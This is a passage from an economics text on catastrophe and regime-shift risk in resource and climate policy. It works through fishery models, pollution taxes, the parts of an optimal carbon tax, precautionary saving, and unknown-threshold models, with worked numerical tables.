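The sum of the last two terms can be positive or negative, so the threat can make the best stock smaller or larger. In the example, suppose the hazard is 5 percent at a stock of 0.475. If $p$ is 1, one more unit of stock is worth 1, and the expected loss from holding it is 0.05 a year. The whole fishery is worth $0.249/0.10$, or about 2.5, so the benefit of preventing collapse is about 2.5 times the amount by which the hazard falls per unit of stock. The threat therefore calls for a larger stock if that amount is more than about 0.02.

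That slope is gentle enough that a hazard falling from 6 percent in an almost empty sea to 4 percent in an unfished one would be about sufficient. Such a small difference is enough because a collapse destroys all future catches as well as the fish now in the water, and the future catches are worth much more.

### A shift that slows growth

In the other version of the model, the fish survive the shift but grow more slowly. In an example from Polasky and colleagues, the sea's carrying capacity falls from 1 to 0.75. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the best stock after the shift is 0.356, so a manager with a stock of 0.475 would immediately sell the excess. An extra unit in the water on the day of the shift can still be sold for the usual profit, so $V_2'(s)$ equals $p$ and the impatience term is zero.

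If the hazard is fixed, the original golden rule $G'(s) = \rho$ still applies and the threat does not change the best stock. The shift would reduce the yearly catch by a quarter, but the manager cannot prevent it, and adjusting the stock early would only reduce profit. If the hazard falls as the stock rises, the rule gains only the prevention term, and the best stock is always larger than it would be without the threat.

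Without any threat, the best stock is 0.475. The table gives the best stock for several slopes of the hazard, assuming that the hazard is linear in the stock and equals 5 percent at 0.475.

| Fall in hazard per unit of stock | Shift destroys the stock | Shift lowers carrying capacity to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| 0.02 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
| 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.489 |
| 0.10 | 0.593 | 0.504 |

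A threat of collapse calls for less caution than a threat of reduced carrying capacity if the hazard is fixed, but for more if the hazard responds strongly to the stock. The manager loses about 2.5 in a collapse and only about 0.56 when carrying capacity falls, so preventing a collapse is worth more than four times as much.

### A risk that people can reduce

The argument for using up a doomed asset applies only to the part of the danger that people cannot change. Suppose the stock is 0.593, the best level for the steepest hazard in the table, and a new manager wrongly treats the hazard as fixed. The manager sells about a quarter of the fish at once and keeps the stock at 0.449. The smaller stock raises the hazard from 3.8 to 5.3 percent a year and cuts the average time to collapse from 26 years to 19. Counting the income from the initial sale, the fishery earns the manager 2.55 instead of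 2.74, a loss of about 7 percent.

Rivalry between users can amplify both the more cautious and the less cautious response to a threat of collapse. When many boats share a fish stock, each takes the hazard as given, like the households in Tsur and Zemel's market. Nkuiya and Diekert describe work by Sakamoto on users who act independently. These users race to take what they can when a collapse looks hard to avoid, but become more cautious and cooperate more when it looks avoidable.

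In Nkuiya and Diekert's own model, the fish stock's growth can vary randomly from year to year, and the cost of fishing can depend on the size of the stock. A fixed hazard of collapse still calls for heavier fishing, and a hazard that is sensitive enough to the stock still calls for caution. With some cost structures, more variable growth is a further reason for caution, but only if there is a risk of collapse.

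### Pollution that may become more harmful

In de Zeeuw and Zemel's pollution model, the shift raises the damage coefficient $\gamma$, which makes clean air more valuable than it was before. This reverses the effect of impatience, so even a fixed hazard calls for caution.

Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, pollution decays at 2 percent a year, and the first unit of emissions brings a benefit of 1. The damage coefficient is 0.001, and the shift would triple it. If the hazard is a fixed 5 percent a year and the economy starts with no pollution, the model's formulas give the results below. In the last row, a doomsday event replaces the rise in damage.

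| | Initial emissions | Long-run pollution | Long-run tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.80 | 25.0 | 0.50 |
| Damage may triple | 0.69 | 18.1 | 0.64 |
| Damage has already tripled | 0.63 | 12.5 | 0.75 |
| Doomsday may come | 0.93 | 33.3 | 0.33 |

The threat that damage will triple lowers emissions by 14 percent from the outset and keeps pollution below its no-threat path at every later date. The tax is higher because pollution emitted now may still be in the air when the damage triples. None of the increase is a hazard premium, because emissions do not affect the hazard.

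If the hazard rises with pollution, the optimal policy is stricter still. With a hazard proportional to the stock that reaches 5 percent at a stock of 18.1, long-run pollution falls to about 16.2 and the tax rises to 0.68. De Zeeuw and Zemel prove that the best level can even be lower than the level that would be best after the shift, here 12.5. A planner in the high-damage regime has no shift left to prevent, whereas a planner still in the low-damage regime does. The condition for this result, at the level of pollution that would be best after the shift, is

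$$P\,h'(P) > 2\,[\rho + h(P)]$$

For the result to hold, a 1 percent rise in the pollution stock must therefore raise the hazard by more than 2 percent. A hazard proportional to the stock does not meet this condition, because it rises by only 1 percent.

A fixed hazard of doomsday lowers the optimal tax, as the background hazard did in Tsur and Zemel's example, whereas the threat of a tripling of damage raises it. The world may end before the pollution does its harm, so more pollution is optimal. If the catastrophe would instead raise the damage coefficient without limit, the best long-run level of pollution would fall to zero.

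At the long-run pollution level in the doomsday row, the yearly damage is greater than the yearly benefit of emissions. The catastrophe is therefore an improvement in the model, which is one reason de Zeeuw and Zemel advise care in basing policy on doomsday models. Adding a constant to utility, so that life is worth living, would not lower the pollution level in that row, because people's actions there don't affect the hazard. If the hazard of doomsday rose with pollution, the threat could make the best policy either stricter or laxer, as in the fishery.

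De Zeeuw and Zemel also consider a planner who knows exactly which pollution level will trigger the rise in damage. In the example, the planner would cross a threshold below about 6.6, because staying under it would mean giving up too many emissions, but would stop at a threshold between 6.6 and 25. In both cases, the planner emits less from the start than if there were no threshold, so the early caution in this model does not depend on uncertainty about when the rise will come.

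A society can also prepare for the shift, for example by building dikes before the sea rises. De Zeeuw and Zemel model this as a single purchase that lowers the damage coefficient after the shift, with the hazard fixed. If protection is cheap, the planner should buy it immediately. At intermediate prices, the planner should wait until pollution reaches a certain level, because protection is worth more when pollution is higher. The option to buy protection later raises optimal emissions even before anyone uses it, because it reduces the damage the planner expects from the shift.

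### When large catches are worth less per fish

The results for the fishery depend on the fixed profit per unit, which allows the manager to sell any excess stock immediately after growth slows without lowering the price. Ren (2014), in *Essays on Natural Resources Management with Potential Regime Shift*, drops this assumption, so that an extra fish is worth less when the catch is large. Catches will be smaller after growth slows, so each fish will be worth more, which is a reason to hold a larger stock now as a form of precautionary saving. But the remaining fish will also reproduce more slowly, which makes them a poorer investment.

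In a version with only two periods, Ren finds that the threat of a small shift leads to heavier fishing if

$$\xi_R > (\eta + \theta)\,\xi_c$$

If the shift lowers the quality of the environment by 1 percent, $\xi_R$ is the percentage fall in the gross return on fish left in the water, and $\xi_c$ is the percentage fall in the later catch. As in the growth model, $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. $\theta$ is zero when the hazard is fixed and increases with the hazard's sensitivity to the stock. A manager who doesn't mind uneven catches has a low $\eta$ and is more likely to fish harder, but a high $\theta$ is a reason for more caution.

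Ren also simulates a fishery with an unlimited future and a 10 percent yearly hazard of a shift. If the shift lowers the growth rate by 5 percent, the best response is usually caution, except when the stock grows slowly, the hazard is fixed and $\eta$ is below about 0.4. If the shift instead lowers the carrying capacity by 5 percent, heavier fishing is optimal for many plausible values of $\eta$ below 2, provided the hazard is fixed or only weakly related to the stock. After such a shift, the existing stock would be too large for the reduced capacity and the manager would want to thin it quickly, so the manager starts thinning it beforehand.

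These results weaken Polasky and colleagues' finding that, when a larger stock lowers the hazard, a threat to growth always calls for caution. *The optimal management of renewable resources* (Ren and Polasky, 2014), the journal version of Ren's analysis, presents heavier fishing as a reasonable possibility. De Zeeuw and He (2017), in *Managing a renewable resource facing the risk of a regime shift*, likewise find that a threat to carrying capacity can call for more caution or less. But it calls for more if the marginal hazard is high enough, so the motive to prevent the shift can still prevail under this different assumption.

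These managers all discount the future at a constant rate and can rely on their successors to follow the plan. *Time-consistent renewable resource management with present bias and regime shifts* (Arvaniti, Krishnamurthy and Crépin, 2023) studies regulators who give extra weight to the immediate future and cannot bind their successors. In its model, growth drops sharply when the fish stock falls below a known threshold. A higher threshold leads the regulators to extract more, because fish left in the water are then more likely to end up in the slow-growing regime. This is a prediction about how short-sighted institutions behave, not a recommendation. The paper also cites experiments in which groups managing a shared resource tended to be cautious.

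### Recovery and multiple steady states

Polasky and colleagues assume no learning and a single, permanent shift. They expect a shift that destroys only part of the stock to give results between those for collapse and those for slower growth.

The case for caution can be stronger when society can recover from the event. Tsur and Zemel's *Pollution control in an uncertain environment* (1998) finds that irreversible events may call for more pollution, but that reversible ones call for less under quite general conditions. If society recovers, clean air will still be useful after the event, so the danger gives society less reason to use it up beforehand. Baggio and Fackler's *Optimal management with reversible regime shifts* (2016) studies a fishery that can switch back and forth between good and bad regimes. The literature review in To's *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis*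 (2025) reports that this study also found that the threat leads to caution.

If the hazard depends on the stock, the golden rule may also have more than one stable solution. The best long-run stock can then depend on the initial stock. At some stock between two such solutions, the manager may be indifferent between building up the stock and running it down.

To shows how a similar split can arise after a shift. His model has no random hazard, but growth is slow below a known tipping point and faster above it. If the gap in growth is large, there can be a second critical level below the tipping point. Cutting the catch until the stock recovers is worthwhile only if the stock is still above this second level, because recovery from below it would take so long that the best policy is to accept the poorer fishery. With hysteresis, fast growth returns only when the stock passes a higher level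 than the one at which growth collapsed, so a brief mistake can lead to a long period of low catches, or to a loss that is not worth reversing.

To's example of hysteresis is the cod fishery in the northwest Atlantic, which collapsed in the early 1990s. The stock recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016 but then leveled off. According to Ren, 40,000 people in Newfoundland lost their jobs, and the local population fell by 10 percent over the following decade.

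## The parts of the optimal carbon tax and the role of saving

Carbon dioxide lowers output a little as the climate warms, may cause a sudden and lasting fall in output, and continues to do damage after such a fall. *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2018) includes all three harms in one model of the world economy and divides the optimal tax into a part for each. People in the model can also save more to prepare for the fall, and whether they should depends partly on how suddenly it comes.

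### A lasting fall in productivity

The model is a Ramsey growth model, the standard economic model of how a society should divide its output between consumption and investment. Firms produce with capital, fossil fuel and renewable energy. Half of the emitted carbon stays in the atmosphere, where it decays at 0.3 percent a year. At some unknown date, a climate tipping point permanently lowers productivity (the output from given inputs) by 20 percent. Flooded cities, farmland turning to desert or a reversal of the Gulf Stream could have such an effect.

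The starting point is 2010, when world output was 63 trillion dollars and the atmosphere held 826 billion tons of carbon. At that carbon level the hazard rate is 2.5 percent a year, which means an average wait of 40 years before a shift. If atmospheric carbon doubles, the hazard rate rises to 6.7 percent and the average wait falls to 15 years. If the hazard rate rose steadily to 6.7 percent over 50 years, the probability of a shift within those 50 years would be 91 percent.

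These hazard rates and the size of the shock are assumptions. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2015), an earlier draft of related work, compares the 20 percent shock with 158 economic disasters in a sample collected by the economist Robert Barro. Each disaster reduced output by at least 10 percent, and the average loss was 20.7 percent. No climate disaster had yet caused a loss of 10 percent, and the draft describes the calibration of climate shocks as very speculative.

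The tax, like any policy here, can also only delay the assumed danger. Even if atmospheric carbon never rose above its 2010 level, a hazard of 2.5 percent a year would make the shift 92 percent likely within a century.

### Three parts of the tax

The first part, which van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call the *risk-averting* part, is the hazard premium. Let $\psi$ be the fraction of emitted carbon that stays in the atmosphere and $\alpha$ the rate at which it decays. With the other symbols as before, this part is

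$$\tau_{\text{risk}}(t) = \frac{\psi}{u'(c(t))}\int_t^\infty e^{-\int_t^s [\rho+\alpha+h(P(x))]\,dx}\; h'(P(s))\,\left[V_1(s)-V_2(s)\right] ds$$

In a steady state, it simplifies to

$$\tau_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\psi\, h'(P)\,(V_1-V_2)}{u'(c)\,[\rho+\alpha+h(P)]}$$

This is the doomsday premium with the loss $V_1 - V_2$ in place of the whole value of the future. The discount rate is again the sum of ordinary discounting, natural decay and the hazard rate.

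The *conventional* part is the ordinary Pigouvian tax on gradual damage. This damage is small in the model. Doubling carbon from its 2010 level lowers productivity by about 2 percent. The conventional part covers only damage done before the shift, so its discount rate also includes the hazard rate.

The *raising-the-stakes* part charges for the damage that today's carbon will do after the shift. At each date, it equals the hazard rate multiplied by the loss to society from an extra unit of carbon if the shift came then. It depends on the level of the hazard rate, whereas the risk-averting part depends on the marginal hazard.

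The table shows the long-run tax, in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, that the economy would approach if the shift never came. The linear and quadratic hazard functions both match the assumed hazards of 2.5 percent at the 2010 carbon level and 6.7 percent at twice that level.

| | Conventional | Risk-averting | Raising the stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ignored | 15.4 | 0 | 0 | 15.4 |
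| 20% productivity shock, linear hazard | 4.3 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 54.8 |
| 20% productivity shock, quadratic hazard | 5.7 | 51.9 | 13.7 | 71.2 |
| The same, with the hazard halved | 8.5 | 54.8 | 9.8 | 73.1 |
| 10% productivity shock, linear hazard | 3.8 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 29.8 |
| 10% productivity shock, quadratic hazard | 4.7 | 24.2 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| After a 20% shock | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |

These dollar figures date from the mid-2010s and are useful today mainly for showing how the parts interact. The threat of a 20 percent fall in productivity raises the tax from about $15 to $55 or $71, and the hazard premium makes up most of the increase.

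Under the linear hazard, the conventional part of the tax falls from 15.4 dollars to 4.3, even though carbon does the same yearly damage to productivity. It falls because the long-run hazard rate of 4.8 percent raises the discount rate from 1.7 to 6.5 percent. The raising-the-stakes part now includes the damage after the shift.

That part, at 15.4 dollars, is larger than the 11-dollar tax after the shift because the economy takes time to shrink. Immediately after the shift, the economy still has its old capital, and the model's formulas give a tax of about 17 dollars, which then falls toward 11. The tax therefore drops from 55 to 17 dollars on the day of the shift, because there is no longer a catastrophe to prevent. *On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World* (Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen, 2021) also finds that the carbon price jumps down when such a tipping point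 occurs.

If the hazard is constant, the risk-averting part is zero but the raising-the-stakes part remains. *Abrupt positive feedback and the social cost of carbon* (van der Ploeg, 2014) studies an abrupt release of greenhouse gases from the ocean floor and the earth's surface, which sets off further warming. It finds that a constant hazard of this release requires no correction to the usual Pigouvian tax. The two results are compatible if the Pigouvian tax already counts the damage expected after the release as well as before it. In that paper, the risk of a release adds a component to the tax that grows with the hazard's sensitivity to temperature or atmospheric carbon.

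### Why half the danger hardly changes the tax

Halving the quadratic hazard at every level of carbon raises the total tax slightly, from 71 to 73 dollars. The steady-state formula explains why, once the loss from the shift is written out:

$$V_1 - V_2 = \frac{u(c)-\rho V_2}{\rho + h(P)}$$

The numerator is the difference between yearly welfare before the shift and after it. Dividing by $\rho + h$ converts this into a total, which is smaller when the hazard is higher because society then expects to enjoy the better regime for less time. The hazard rate therefore appears twice in the denominator of the tax, once in the loss and once in the discount rate.

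The table below applies the formula to van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's results for a 20 percent shock. The loss is the value that makes the formula give their tax.

| | Linear | Quadratic | Quadratic, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric carbon (billion tons) | 1,287 | 1,161 | 1,119 |
| Hazard rate per year | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Marginal hazard per billion tons of carbon | 0.0050% | 0.0041% | 0.0018% |
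| Loss from the shift (trillion dollars) | 330 | 455 | 720 |
| Effective years | 15 | 20 | 31 |
| Risk-averting part of the tax (dollars) | 35.0 | 51.9 | 54.8 |

A billion tons of carbon dioxide contain 0.27 billion tons of carbon, half of which stays in the atmosphere. In the linear case, this raises the hazard rate by 0.0007 percent a year. Multiplying that increase by a loss of 330 trillion dollars gives an expected cost of 2.3 billion dollars a year, or 2.30 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. Over 15 effective years, that comes to 35 dollars per ton.

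Halving the quadratic hazard reduces the marginal hazard by 56 percent, but the loss from the shift rises by 58 percent and the number of effective years by 52 percent. Together, these increases slightly more than offset the reduction. The rise in the conventional part of the tax and the fall in the raising-the-stakes part nearly cancel out.

The formula also shows how far this can go. Suppose that the carbon stock and the yearly loss stay the same while the whole hazard function becomes larger or smaller by some factor. The risk-averting part is then proportional to

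$$\frac{h}{(\rho+h)(\rho+\alpha+h)}$$

The risk-averting part is greatest when $h = \sqrt{\rho(\rho+\alpha)}$. With the model's discount rate of 1.4 percent, the peak is at a hazard rate of about 1.5 percent a year, which is almost exactly the economy's rate under the halved quadratic hazard. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so cutting the original quadratic hazard to a tenth of its size, with carbon unchanged, would lower the risk-averting part by only about 35 percent.

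The linear hazard starts further above the peak, so halving it has a larger effect, raising the total tax from 55 to 77 dollars. Someone who learned that the danger was half as great as feared would then have reason to raise the tax. The background hazard of doomsday lowered the tax in Tsur and Zemel's example for the same reason.

### Linear and quadratic hazards

The shape of the hazard function matters most when carbon does no gradual damage. The long-run tax is then 22 dollars with the linear hazard and 57 dollars with the quadratic one. Little of this gap comes from the quadratic hazard getting steeper as carbon accumulates, because its marginal hazard is only about 10 percent higher at the carbon levels where the economy settles.

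The main difference is the level of the hazard. The quadratic function is nearly flat at first and steep later, which creates a strong incentive to keep atmospheric carbon below the steep part. Carbon settles at 1,281 billion tons with the quadratic function, where the hazard is 3.8 percent, and at 1,623 billion tons with the linear function, where the hazard is 6.5 percent. The lower hazard rate makes the tax 2.3 times as high, on top of the 10 percent from the marginal hazard.

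Under the linear hazard, adding gradual damage raises the tax from 22 to 55 dollars, although gradual damage alone justifies a tax of only 15. Gradual damage gives society another reason to emit less, so atmospheric carbon falls to 1,287 billion tons. Less carbon lowers the hazard rate without changing the marginal hazard, so the risk-averting part of the tax rises from 22 to 35 dollars. Under the quadratic hazard, less carbon also lowers the marginal hazard, and the risk-averting part falls slightly, from 57 to 52 dollars.

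The shape of the hazard function also affects how the tax changes over time. In van der Ploeg's model of abrupt feedback, the tax overshoots its long-run level if the function is sufficiently convex (it gets steeper quickly enough) and undershoots that level if the function is linear.

The linear and quadratic hazard functions pass through the same two points, so evidence about the danger at those two levels of carbon would not settle which function is right. They differ greatly beyond those points. If atmospheric carbon reached four times its 2010 level, the hazard would be 15 percent a year with the linear function and 40 percent with the quadratic one.

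### Smaller and temporary shocks

Halving the productivity shock reduces the tax more than halving the hazard does. With a linear hazard, cutting the shock from 20 to 10 percent lowers the tax from 55 dollars to 30 and its risk-averting part by almost two thirds. The yearly loss after the shift falls by more than half, from about 21 trillion dollars to 9 trillion, because each lost dollar reduces welfare more when the total loss is larger. More carbon also accumulates when the shock is smaller, which raises the hazard rate and shortens the period over which delaying the shift is beneficial.

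Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw try three other shocks, all with the quadratic hazard:

| | Conventional | Risk-averting | Raising the stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity rises from 3 to 4 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 20.2 | 26.5 |
| Atmospheric carbon jumps by 20% | 3.8 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 16.9 |
| A fifth of all capital is lost | 3.8 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 18.5 |

Losing a fifth of all capital is far less harmful than losing a fifth of productivity, because people can rebuild capital. The capital loss is about 87 trillion dollars, which at a discount rate of 1.4 percent is equivalent to losing 1.2 trillion dollars a year forever. The productivity shock costs the equivalent of 21 trillion a year. Delaying the capital loss therefore gains little, and the hazard premium is only 2.50 dollars. The other two parts of the tax add up to 16 dollars, close to the tax without any threat, so the threat mostly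 divides the ordinary damage into damage before and after the event.

A jump in atmospheric carbon is recoverable too, since the extra carbon eventually decays. It also does little harm in this model, where 20 percent more carbon lowers productivity by less than 1 percent. The result would not hold for a release that set off further releases, and the 2015 draft notes that such feedback could justify spending much more on prevention.

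*Climate sensitivity* is the warming, in degrees Celsius, from a doubling of atmospheric carbon. A rise in it is permanent, but the hazard premium is still small because the loss is small. At twice the carbon of 2010, the gradual fall in productivity would be 3.4 percent instead of 2.0 percent. In this model, the hazard premium is large only if the loss is both lasting and large. Most of the tax reflects the greater damage that carbon would do after the rise in climate sensitivity.

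### Saving before the shift

A tax can delay the fall in productivity, and extra capital can soften it. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw add a term to the standard rule for how fast consumption should grow:

$$\frac{\dot c}{c} = \sigma\,(r + \theta - \rho), \qquad \theta = h(P)\left[\frac{u'(c_2)}{u'(c_1)} - 1\right]$$

Here $r$ is the return on capital after depreciation, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are consumption just before and just after the shift. The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how readily people accept uneven consumption over time in exchange for a better return. It equals $1/\eta$, where $\eta$, as before, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

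The new term $\theta$ is the *precautionary return*. If consumption drops at the shift, a dollar of capital becomes more valuable to its owners, and $\theta$ is the expected gain per year. In form, $\theta$ is the impatience term from the fishery's golden rule with the sign reversed. In the long run, society invests until $r = \rho - \theta$, so it accepts a lower return from production when capital also serves as insurance.

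With a 20 percent shock and a linear hazard, the precautionary return is 1.1 percent a year. The required return on capital falls from 1.4 to 0.3 percent, and the capital stock is 30 percent larger than if society ignored the threat. With a quadratic hazard, the capital stock is 23 percent larger. Halving the quadratic hazard barely affects the tax but lowers the precautionary return from 0.90 to 0.56 percent and the extra capital from 87 to 48 trillion dollars.

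Under the model's rule for consumption after the shift, extra capital acts as insurance by making the immediate fall in consumption smaller. In an economy that ignored the threat, consumption would fall at once from 57 to about 47 trillion dollars a year, or 18 percent. With the extra capital of the linear case, it falls from 58 to about 53 trillion, or 10 percent. People then gradually run down the capital, and consumption ends up at 41 trillion.

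The extra capital raises emissions, because a larger economy uses more energy. If the hazard is constant and carbon does no gradual damage, the optimal tax is zero, and precautionary saving raises long-run atmospheric carbon from 1,731 to 1,838 billion tons. The 2015 draft likens this to the "Green Paradox", the economist Hans-Werner Sinn's term for climate policies that increase emissions. A threat to the capital stock has the same effect even with a tax. Society builds up 15 percent more capital, and the world becomes slightly warmer than if nobody had prepared.

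Households may do this saving without government help, since they gain from their own capital when productivity falls. If they save too little, the draft recommends subsidizing capital. A carbon tax alone would not be enough in that case, unlike in Tsur and Zemel's market, where households saved the right amount for the hazard they faced.

### Seawalls and other adaptation capital

Society can also invest in *adaptation capital*, such as seawalls, storm barriers and restored marshes, which makes the shock smaller. Unlike ordinary capital, which produces goods both before and after the shift, adaptation capital is useful only once the shift has happened. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, society cannot turn it back into factories afterwards.

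At the best mix, the last dollar of productive capital has the same expected return as the last dollar of adaptation capital. A factory's return is what it adds to output, and a seawall's is the hazard rate multiplied by the benefit of a smaller shock, after subtracting the value of the factory society could have had instead. Society should therefore build more adaptation capital when the hazard rate is higher, including when more atmospheric carbon raises it. A richer society should also build more, because the paper assumes that adaptation is worth more when there is more capital to protect. Society should build no seawalls if even the first would not be worth the factory it replaces.

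The paper gives no dollar figures for adaptation, but we can roughly estimate its effect on the tax from the results for the smaller shock. If seawalls cheaply reduced a 20 percent shock to 10 percent, the tax with a linear hazard would fall from 55 to about 30 dollars. The precautionary return would also fall by about half, so society would need less extra ordinary capital.

### When the threat calls for less saving

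Extra saving is justified only if consumption drops at the moment of the shift. If consumption jumps up instead, $\theta$ is negative and the threat makes it optimal to hold less capital. $\theta$ is always negative for a doomsday event, where it equals $-h$.

It can also happen after a shift that people survive. They are poorer, which is a reason to consume less, but capital is also less productive, which is a reason to keep less of it and consume the rest. The elasticity of substitution decides which reason is stronger. Suppose that output is $A\sqrt{K}$, where $A$ is productivity, and that capital does not depreciate. If the elasticity is exactly 2, the best level of consumption is

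$$c = 2\rho K$$

Productivity does not appear in this rule, so consumption does not change immediately when productivity falls. This makes $\theta$ zero, and the threat does not affect saving. If the elasticity is below 2, people dislike uneven consumption enough that they should save more in response to the threat, but if it is above 2, they tolerate it well enough that they should save less.

The threshold depends on how important capital is in production. The same calculation for van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's economy, with a constant hazard and no gradual damage, gives a threshold of about 3. Their main value for the elasticity is 0.5, far below the threshold, so extra saving is optimal. With a quadratic hazard and no gradual damage, raising the elasticity to 0.8 lowers the precautionary return from 0.99 to 0.57 percent and the capital stock from 486 to 436 trillion dollars. That is still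 more than the 392 trillion without a threat. The tax falls only from 57 to 51 dollars.

In this utility function, a higher elasticity also means less aversion to risk, so the experiment changes both. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2018), the journal version of the 2015 draft, uses more general preferences that separate the two.

A very convex hazard function can also reverse the result. Optimal fossil fuel use may then be so low that the optimal capital stock is smaller than it would be without the threat of catastrophe.

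Delayed damage causes the reversal most relevant to real tipping points. The calculations above assume that productivity falls by the full 20 percent on the day of the shift. The journal version lets the damage build up gradually and finds that if the average lag is long enough, the threat makes it optimal to save less beforehand, because there is no sudden drop in income to insure against and people can still adjust their saving after the shift has begun.

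Real lags may be long. According to the 2015 draft, a reversal of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation and the thawing of permafrost may each take a century to have their full effect, and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica may take three centuries to disappear. The advice to build up 20 or 30 percent more capital therefore applies to sudden damage and may be wrong for these slower changes. Delay also weakens the case for a high tax, because at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, a loss that begins a century after the shift counts for only a quarter as much as one that begins immediately.

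## Taxes when the danger is a threshold nobody has located

In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, a high carbon stock stays dangerous for as long as it lasts. If an ice sheet instead collapses at a fixed but unknown temperature, a world that stops warming faces no new danger, and 1 degree of warming is known to be safe once it has happened without a collapse.

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare these two kinds of model and point out that they make opposite assumptions about the past. Under a stock-dependent hazard, the catastrophe is bound to come, and people can only delay it or limit the harm. Survival teaches them nothing. Under an unknown threshold, people are certain that they have avoided the catastrophe so far, and each safe step rules out part of the range where the threshold could lie. (For AI, the matching terms are state hazard, the danger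 per month of having a system of a given capability, and step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained.)

A threshold model also has a hazard rate, but it depends on how fast the stock $P$ is rising. Let $F(P)$ be the probability that the threshold lies below $P$, and $f(P)$ the corresponding density. While the stock is at its highest level yet, the hazard rate is

$$h = \lambda(P)\,\dot P, \qquad \lambda(P) = \frac{f(P)}{1-F(P)}$$

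The risk of crossing the threshold is zero except when the stock of pollution is rising above its previous peak. The probability of ever crossing the threshold therefore depends only on the highest level the stock reaches, not on how quickly it gets there or how long it stays.

### A range of resting points

The economist Murray Kemp introduced this kind of problem in 1976 by asking how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, applied it to greenhouse gases. Without a threat of catastrophe, there is one best long-run level of pollution, and society should move toward it from any starting point. With an unknown threshold, they found a range of levels at which society should hold pollution steady by keeping emissions equal to natural removal. If pollution starts outside that range, it should move to the nearest end.

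De Zeeuw and Zemel's pollution model shows why. With the parameter values used earlier, the best long-run stock is 25 without a threat, and the shift triples the damage from pollution. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 50, and the stock has risen to $P$ without a shift. Raising it permanently by one more unit brings a net gain of $(25-P)/15$ if this does not trigger the shift. The chance that the threshold lies within that unit is about $1/(50-P)$. The loss from a shift is the value of staying at $P$ forever minus the value after the shift.

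| Highest stock so far | Gain from one more unit | Chance of a shift | Loss from a shift | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 2.9% | 7.2 | 0.21 |
| 19.7 | 0.35 | 3.3% | 10.8 | 0.35 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 3.6% | 12.4 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0 | 4.0% | 14.3 | 0.57 |

A society with little pollution should let the stock rise to 19.7 and stop, because the added risk from the next unit would outweigh its benefit. A society already at 22 should stay there. Going further would also add more risk than benefit, while cutting back would give up benefits without reducing the risk, since every level up to 22 has proved safe. The same reasoning applies to any stock from 19.7 to 25. Above 25, the stock should fall to 25, because the extra pollution does more harm than good even without a threat of catastrophe.

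Tsur and Zemel give a more general argument in their 2012 survey. The best path in problems of this kind never reverses direction, so if pollution started to fall, it would keep falling, and the danger would be zero from then on. The planner would then face the ordinary problem without a threat, in which the best policy from any level below 25 is to pollute more. A falling path therefore cannot be optimal from those levels.

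The tax that keeps the stock constant is 0.61 at a stock of 19.7 and 0.50 at a stock of 25. Two otherwise identical societies can therefore have different optimal taxes, and the one that has polluted more has the lower tax. If the hazard depended on the stock, as in the earlier example, both would move to a stock of 16.2 and a tax of 0.68.

Comparing staying put with taking one small step is enough to find the interval, without solving for the whole optimal path. Each safe step now gives information about where the threshold is, but the planner still doesn't need to revise the plan before a shift happens, just as under a stock-dependent hazard.

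### Stopping at the edge

Stopping at the edge of the safe region can also be optimal when people know where the threshold is. In To's fishery, if the manager would otherwise fish the stock down past the tipping point, and fast growth is valuable enough, the best policy is to let the stock fall exactly to that point and no further. A small disturbance can then cause a large fall in growth and catches.

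*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) adds random shocks to a resource whose tipping point is unknown. While the stock is above its lowest level so far, the manager faces no immediate danger and learns nothing about the tipping point. But a run of bad shocks can push the stock to a new low even if the manager takes nothing, so stopping at the previous low is no longer completely safe.

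When the stock is at a record low, the best policy depends on the resource and on what remains after tipping. It may be best to let the stock recover and harvest only what exceeds a limit that depends on the record low. In other cases, it is better to take a large harvest immediately and then follow that rule. In still other cases, no policy is best. The manager would like to take a large harvest all at once, but only if it wouldn't cross the tipping point, which nobody can check in advance. By harvesting fast enough to locate the tipping point quickly, the manager can get as close to this ideal as they like, but can't reach it.

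### A climate model with an unknown threshold

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, put an unknown temperature threshold into DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. Crossing the threshold permanently changes how the climate works. They consider two such changes, one at a time:

- **Stronger feedbacks.** Climate sensitivity rises from 3 degrees to 4, 5 or 6, for example because thawing permafrost releases methane.
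- **Weaker carbon sinks.** The flow of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere falls by 25, 50 or 75 percent, for example because oceans and soils absorb less.

Most earlier models simply assumed a size for the loss. Here it comes from the altered climate and from how well people adapt their policy to it. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are again the values before and after the shift, $b$ is the discount factor for one year and $h$ is the chance of crossing the threshold during that year, the value before tipping is

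$$V_1(\text{now}) = \max\left\{\,u + b\left[(1-h)\,V_1(\text{next year}) + h\,V_2(\text{next year})\right]\right\}$$

The model also averages over random changes in the weather, but these cannot trigger the threshold themselves.

The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper bound $\bar T$. The chance of crossing it in a year is therefore the rise in temperature divided by the unexplored range:

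$$h = \frac{T_{t+1}-T_t}{\bar T-T_t}$$
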